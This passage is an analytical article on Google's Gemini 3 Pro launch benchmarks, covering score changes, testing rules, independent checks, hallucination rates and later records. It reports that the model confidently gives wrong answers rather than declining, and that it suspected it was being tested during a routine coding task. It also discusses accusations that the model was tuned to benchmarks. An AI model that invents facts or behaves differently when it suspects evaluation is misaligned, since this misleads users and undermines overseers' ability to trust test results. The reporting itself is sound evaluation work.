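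These margins are somewhat too wide because the models answered the same questions and Google published only totals. Still, the leads on Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 are too large to be luck, while those on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench 2.0 could be. AIME has only 30 problems, so Gemini's one-point lead there amounts to about a third of a problem. Google's table has no error margins, but the testing company Vals AI includes them with its own scores for the model in *Gemini 3 Pro (11/25)* (2025).

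Google also made a broader claim in the announcement than in the card. In the card, it wrote that Gemini 3 Pro "significantly outperforms" Gemini 2.5 Pro "across a range of benchmarks". In the announcement, Hassabis and colleagues extended this to "every major AI benchmark". The new model did score higher than its predecessor on every test in the table, but on Global PIQA, a test of common sense across languages, it improved only from 91.5% to 93.4%. For SWE-bench Verified, the announcement compares Gemini 3 Pro only with its predecessor and leaves out the two rivals that scored higher.

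### What changed between the early copy and the launch

Google made two changes to the figures. The first was to GPT-5.1's score on MMMU-Pro, a test of ability with images. The score was 80.8% in the early copy that morning and 76.0% at the launch a few hours later. Gemini 3 Pro's score stayed at 81.0%, so its lead grew from 0.2 points, or three or four questions, to 5.0 points. The first lead was effectively a tie, while the second is well outside the margin of error.

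The earlier figure, 80.8%, is very unlikely to be a copying mistake. It appears in transcriptions by a Hacker News user and by Kellogg, which seem to be independent because Kellogg's has errors in the document-reading row that the other lacks. The new figure, 76.0%, dates from launch day at the latest. It appears in a transcription that Willison had Gemini 3 Pro itself make that day from an image of the launch table, and in a December copy of Google's product page.

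Google has given no known reason for the change. MMMU-Pro has two versions, one that gives the model the question as text with an image and one that puts the whole question inside an image. Google later averaged the two, according to Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Deep Think, and Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation*. Neither document explains where the two figures for GPT-5.1 came from. The new figure helped Google, but that doesn't show it was wrong. The Decoder reports that the outside tester Artificial Analysis also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on MMMU-Pro.

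The second change was an extra row for Humanity's Last Exam with web search and code execution. Gemini 3 Pro scored 45.8%, 8.3 points more than without tools. Google left the cells for the other three models empty, so the row can't be used to compare Gemini with them. The benchmark's questions are public, so a model with web search might find the answers online. When Google DeepMind tested Deep Think in February 2026, it blocked websites that could contain benchmark results, such as Hugging Face.

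A label may also have been corrected. Both early transcriptions call the multilingual test "MMLU", the name of an older test in English, while the launch table has "MMMLU". Two people could easily drop the same M, though, so this is much weaker evidence than their agreement on 80.8%.

### Who ran the tests, and under what rules

Google described its comparison rules in a separate methodology document linked from the card. A Hacker News commenter quoted the rule on rivals' reasoning settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, Google wrote, "we default to reporting high reasoning results". If none had been reported, Google used the best reasoning result it could find.

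The equivalent document for Deep Think gives fuller rules, and those for November were probably similar. Google DeepMind counted a single attempt at each question for its own models unless it noted otherwise. On smaller benchmarks it averaged several trials, which reduces the effect of luck. This is much stricter than the rule in its cybersecurity tests, where one success in up to 200 attempts was enough. For rival models, Google DeepMind mostly used figures published by the companies that made them. It ran its own tests of those models only where it could find neither a published figure nor an official leaderboard score. It took the ARC-AGI-2 results from the ARC Prize website. They cover the "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation does not publish but has to send to a company's servers to test a commercial model.

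Using published figures protects Google from the accusation that it tested rival models badly. But each company may use its own prompts, number of trials and software around the model, so two scores in the same row may not come from the same test conditions. The SWE-bench row shows signs of this. Google labelled it "Single attempt", but GPT-5.1's 76.3% would be 381.5 tasks out of 500, so that figure must be an average over several runs or come from a different number of tasks.

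The November table also did not show which reasoning setting each model used. The later table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists these settings in its column headings, including "Thinking (High)" for Google's models and "Thinking (Max)" for Anthropic's.

### Objections on the day

Some readers objected within hours. The most serious accusation was that Google had compared its model with rivals whose reasoning was switched off. This claim came from the AI-generated column of wrong numbers, and Google's rule on reasoning settings shows that the claim was false.

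The complaint about missing rivals had more substance. Kellogg noticed that the table had no GPT-5 Pro, which was OpenAI's most powerful model, no Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI, and no Chinese models. He thought the choice of benchmarks left out little of importance. Google did include GPT-5 Pro in a chart it published with the launch:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro |
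|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 41.0% | 37.5% | 30.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.8% | 91.9% | 88.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 45.1% | 31.1% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 Pro on all three tests, so Google had not left out a rival that was stronger on them. Deep Think could run code, which makes its lead on ARC-AGI-2 harder to interpret.

One Hacker News commenter defended the absence of Grok on the grounds that few people used it, but usage is irrelevant to a comparison of abilities. A better defence is that xAI had released Grok 4.1 only the day before, though that doesn't explain the absence of Grok 4, which had been available since July. Nobody in the discussion gave a reason for leaving out the Chinese models.

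Several commenters pointed out that GPT-5.1-Codex, a version of GPT-5.1 that OpenAI had trained further for programming, scored 57.8% on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, compared with Gemini's 54.2%. Others replied that Google was comparing general models and could not include every specialised variant. The critics answered that this variant was the default in OpenAI's own coding tools. Both sides are right, and the more useful comparison depends on whether the reader wants a general model or a programming tool. But the two scores also came from different agents, the software that lets a model issue commands and see the results. GPT-5.1-Codex ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, while Google's figures are for Terminus-2. The benchmark has only 89 tasks, so a gap of 3.6 points would mean little even with the same agent. Google did not claim first place on this benchmark in its announcement.

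The broadest objection was that companies can tune their models to public tests. One commenter noted that it is much easier to do well on Humanity's Last Exam after seeing the questions. Others gave four replies:

- The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam keep a private set of questions to detect such tuning, and they had not flagged any model. This is reassuring only if they had already checked this one, which was hours old.
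- All companies tune their models, so the comparison is still fair. That works only if they all do it to the same degree.
- Companies would not cheat deliberately, but they naturally improve whatever they can measure. This is plausible, and it means that scores can rise faster than usefulness without anybody acting in bad faith.
- The organisers had selected questions that earlier models got wrong, partly by bad luck, so newer models would score higher even without having seen them. This may explain part of the general rise in scores. It does not explain why Gemini 3 Pro was 11 points ahead of GPT-5.1, since both were newer models.

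Another commenter suspected that the ARC-AGI-2 score came from the public tasks, which could have been in the training data. The "ARC Prize Verified" label is good evidence against this, because the foundation uses unpublished tasks for verified scores. This makes the ARC-AGI-2 score the least likely of the three main results to reflect training on the test tasks, even though the benchmark has the fewest tasks.

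Readers also asked for information missing from the table. One wanted to know how many tokens each model had used, since a higher score might reflect longer and more expensive reasoning. Another wanted a test of flattery. Google wrote in the announcement that Gemini 3 Pro shows "reduced sycophancy", but none of the 20 benchmarks measures it.

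## How the capability claims held up after the launch

Outside testers got much the same scores as Google on the main benchmarks. They also measured how often Gemini 3 Pro gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one, a figure the launch table left out.

### Independent measurements and copies

Some scores that seem to confirm the model card's claims are copies of the same measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, 93% on GPQA Diamond and 31% on ARC-AGI-2. Of these tests, Epoch ran only GPQA Diamond itself. It takes its ARC-AGI-2 scores from an outside leaderboard, and Humanity's Last Exam is not on its list of internal tests.

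The clearest separate check on the Humanity's Last Exam claim comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Google gave it access to the model before the launch, and Artificial Analysis ran ten benchmarks of its own choice.

| Benchmark | Google's figure | Outside figure | Who ran the outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 31.1% | ARC Prize (Google quotes this result) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 37% | Artificial Analysis |
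| GPQA Diamond | 91.9% | 93% | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 73% | Epoch AI |

Google's 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam may not be its own measurement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) attributes Gemini 3 Pro's score to the leaderboard of Scale AI, which helped create the benchmark. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists 37.52%, plus or minus 1.90 points. If Google already used that result in November, the two figures come from the same test. A University of Sydney (2026) article quotes a leaderboard score of 38.3%. Epoch's 38% could be a rounding of either number.

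Epoch AI measured a slightly higher GPQA Diamond score for Gemini 3 Pro than Google reported. Epoch says it runs most models 16 times on this test and averages the results. It had also measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with Google's claim of 86.4%, a gap well within the margin of error. Neither check suggests that Google inflates its GPQA scores.

Epoch's SWE-bench Verified results reverse the order of two models in Google's table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71%, two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, whereas the companies' own figures put it one point ahead. Both models scored lower than their makers reported, probably because Epoch uses its own software around the model. The benchmark has only 500 tasks, so neither gap means much. *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Gemini 3 Pro held first place on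 this benchmark for about a week after the launch, but Google's own table has Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of it.

Gemini 3 Pro also led the two best-known overall rankings. Artificial Analysis put it three points above GPT-5.1 in its index and first on five of the index's ten tests. That is a smaller share than the 19 out of 20 in Google's comparison, partly because Artificial Analysis included many more models. Epoch ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of the 147 models it was tracking at the time. Epoch computes its ranking from benchmark scores, including some it collects from others, so the ranking is not a separate test.

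### The hallucination rate

In the launch announcement, Hassabis and colleagues cited the model's 72.1% score on SimpleQA Verified as "great progress on factual accuracy". From this and other scores, they concluded that the model could solve complex problems "with a high degree of reliability". But a single percentage does not distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance, a difference that matters a great deal for reliability.

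Two days before the launch, Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test that separates wrong answers from refusals. It has 6,000 factual questions in 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partly correct answers and refusals. At launch, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model, 53%, but its hallucination rate was 88%.

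Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 3 Pro answers 53 correctly. Of the other 47, it gets about 41 (88%) wrong, and it declines to answer or is partly right on the remaining 6. The 88% is therefore a share of those 47 questions, not of all its answers. It means that when the model doesn't have the correct answer, it usually gives a wrong one instead of declining.

Press reports of the rivals' hallucination rates are unreliable. Artificial Analysis' own data gives 51% for GPT-5.1, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives 81% and the DeepLearning.AI article gives 5%. The Decoder may have used the figure for the older GPT-5, which is 82%, and the DeepLearning.AI article probably dropped a digit. The table below converts Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* data, as of March 2026, into results per 100 questions. By then, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and hallucination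 rate were both about three percentage points higher than at launch.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 53 | 8 | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 38 | 32 | 30 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% |

Gemini 3 Pro gave fewer wrong answers than its predecessor because it had more factual knowledge. It gave eight more wrong answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.1 or Claude, but also many more correct ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Gemini 3 Pro is clearly ahead. GPT-5.1 becomes the better choice once a wrong answer does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, which is plausible in law or medicine.

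Artificial Analysis tests what a model can recall, and a model with web search could look up some of what it doesn't know. But it may not search when it has high confidence in a false answer. Scale's results also point to overconfidence. Scale has each model report its confidence in its answers, and Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error, roughly the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 57 percentage points.

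Google's reliability claim was therefore much too strong, at least for factual questions. The results were somewhat better for customer service. Princeton University researchers tested AI agents on simulated airline requests, and Gemini 3 Pro completed 58.8% of the tasks, up from 52.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose only from 0.74 to 0.77.

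### Test scores and paid work

Gemini 3 Pro, which was described as having "PhD-level reasoning," scored 1% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Epoch. This benchmark, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's.

Gemini 3 Pro scored 1% on the Remote Labor Index, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 2%. The projects were too hard for every model of the time, so these scores don't show that Gemini 3 Pro was worse than its rivals or better than its predecessor. By November 2026, the best score on the index was 41%. On GDPval, which tests smaller, self-contained professional tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 40%, compared with 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude.

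### The dispute over tuning to benchmarks

Soon after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of users' reactions to the model. Many were enthusiastic, but one user called it "oddly benchmarkmaxed", meaning that Google had optimised it for tests and neglected ordinary use. Mowshowitz partly agreed: he believed the scores were real, but thought training had made the model favour the expected answer so strongly that it would omit awkward details or invent facts.

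Andreas Stuhlmüller's company Elicit, which makes a research assistant, tested Gemini 3 Pro on questions about scientific papers. It answered about 95% correctly, compared with 90% for Elicit's existing system. But in 6% of cases it wrongly reported that the paper didn't contain the answer, a mistake the existing system never made. It also tended to play down contradictions between studies. Stuhlmüller concluded that Google had traded carefulness for higher average accuracy.

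Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, found that Gemini 3 Pro treated her articles as fiction because it did not accept that the year was 2025. During a routine coding task, it estimated a 10% to 65% chance that it was being tested. Blair suspected that Google had trained it on so many evaluations that it expected them everywhere. Its January 2025 knowledge cutoff can explain the confusion about the date, but not the suspicion of being tested.

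The most concrete evidence that Gemini 3's training data included ARC material comes from ARC Prize. The model receives ARC tasks as grids of numbers, and the testers' prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet while reasoning about one task, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC's code assigns to those numbers. ARC Prize (2025) took this as a strong sign that the training data contained a lot of ARC material.

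That doesn't mean Google cheated. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation publishes practice tasks, including 400 from the first version of the test, so that people and models can learn the format. But if the public and hidden tasks are very similar, a model can do well on the hidden ones by practising on the public ones. ARC Prize believes that this is happening with several companies' models, but it could not tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised the scores. The "verified" label therefore rules out memorised answers but not heavy practice. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Mike Knoop on Gemini 3's ARC-AGI results* (2025), the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop said that Gemini 3 also made obvious mistakes on dozens of tasks from the first, easier version, and he had no explanation for them.

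Gemini 3 Pro also improved on tests that Google could hardly have tuned it for. The clearest case is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis announced two days before the launch and which keeps 90% of its questions private. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best accuracy on it by 14 points.

Other results outside Google's table are similar:

- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, it scored 37.6% on the three lower tiers and 18.8% on the hardest. GPT-5.1 scored 31.0% and 12.5%, according to AIgazine's *Gemini 3 Pro hits 38% on FrontierMath*.
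- The evaluation group METR estimates how long a software task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Epoch lists 3 hours 44 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro, about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- On WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine learning problems, it scored 69.9%, the highest of any model, and set records on 7 of the 17 tasks.

Gemini 3 Pro is very unlikely to have gained this much on so many unrelated tests because it had seen the answers. The critics' milder claim, that Google trained it to answer even when it was likely to be wrong, is harder to dismiss. Artificial Analysis argues that most tests encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer. All three of the benchmarks that Google emphasised most are scored this way. But the tendency was not new, since Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed almost as often.

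Higher accuracy also did not require so much guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released three months later, had nearly the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro on AA-Omniscience but gave just over half as many wrong answers.

### Later records on the three main benchmarks

Gemini 3 Pro's ARC-AGI-2 score was the first of its results to be beaten. About a week after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% in ARC Prize's testing at $2.20 per task. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31% at $0.81 per task. The startup Poetiq then raised Gemini 3 Pro's score to 54%, at about $31 per task, using software that made the model check and revise its answers.

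In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1%, and an upgraded Deep Think reached 84.6%. Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that this Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite being named "Gemini 3 Deep Think". By November 2026, the best score on Epoch's page was 95%, more than three times the launch result that had looked like a breakthrough.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly. The upgraded Deep Think scored 48.4% without tools in February, and Anthropic reported 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5 in June, according to LLM Reference's *Humanity's Last Exam*. In late November, the highest score on Scale's leaderboard was 54.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5% was still the eighth-highest. In September, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a corrected and regularly updated edition of the test that researchers can switch to once errors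 in the original questions begin to limit scores.

GPQA Diamond had little room left for improvement. Epoch's best score is 97%, four points above its result for Gemini 3 Pro. The highest Epoch result in LLM Reference's *GPQA* is 96.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Vals AI has retired the benchmark. The top three models in its final ranking, *GPQA Diamond* (2026), are less than one percentage point apart, or one or two questions out of 198.

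By mid-November 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had fallen from 1st of 147 models to 55th of 240 in Epoch AI's overall ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 38th.

### The shutdown of the preview model

By August 2026, Google had marked the preview model as "Shut down" on its developer page. Google has never released the model's weights, the parameters needed to run it, so outsiders can no longer repeat the November tests on the model Google launched. Gemini 3.1 Pro is not a substitute because its scores and hallucination rate are very different.

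Epoch publishes logs of most of its own runs, including the model's responses and how Epoch graded them, so readers can still look for grading errors on GPQA Diamond. But nobody can try a different prompt or find out whether Epoch's software caused the missing 3 points on SWE-bench Verified. New tests can't include the model either. Epoch has since replaced FrontierMath with a second version, and has no score for Gemini 3 Pro on its hardest tier.
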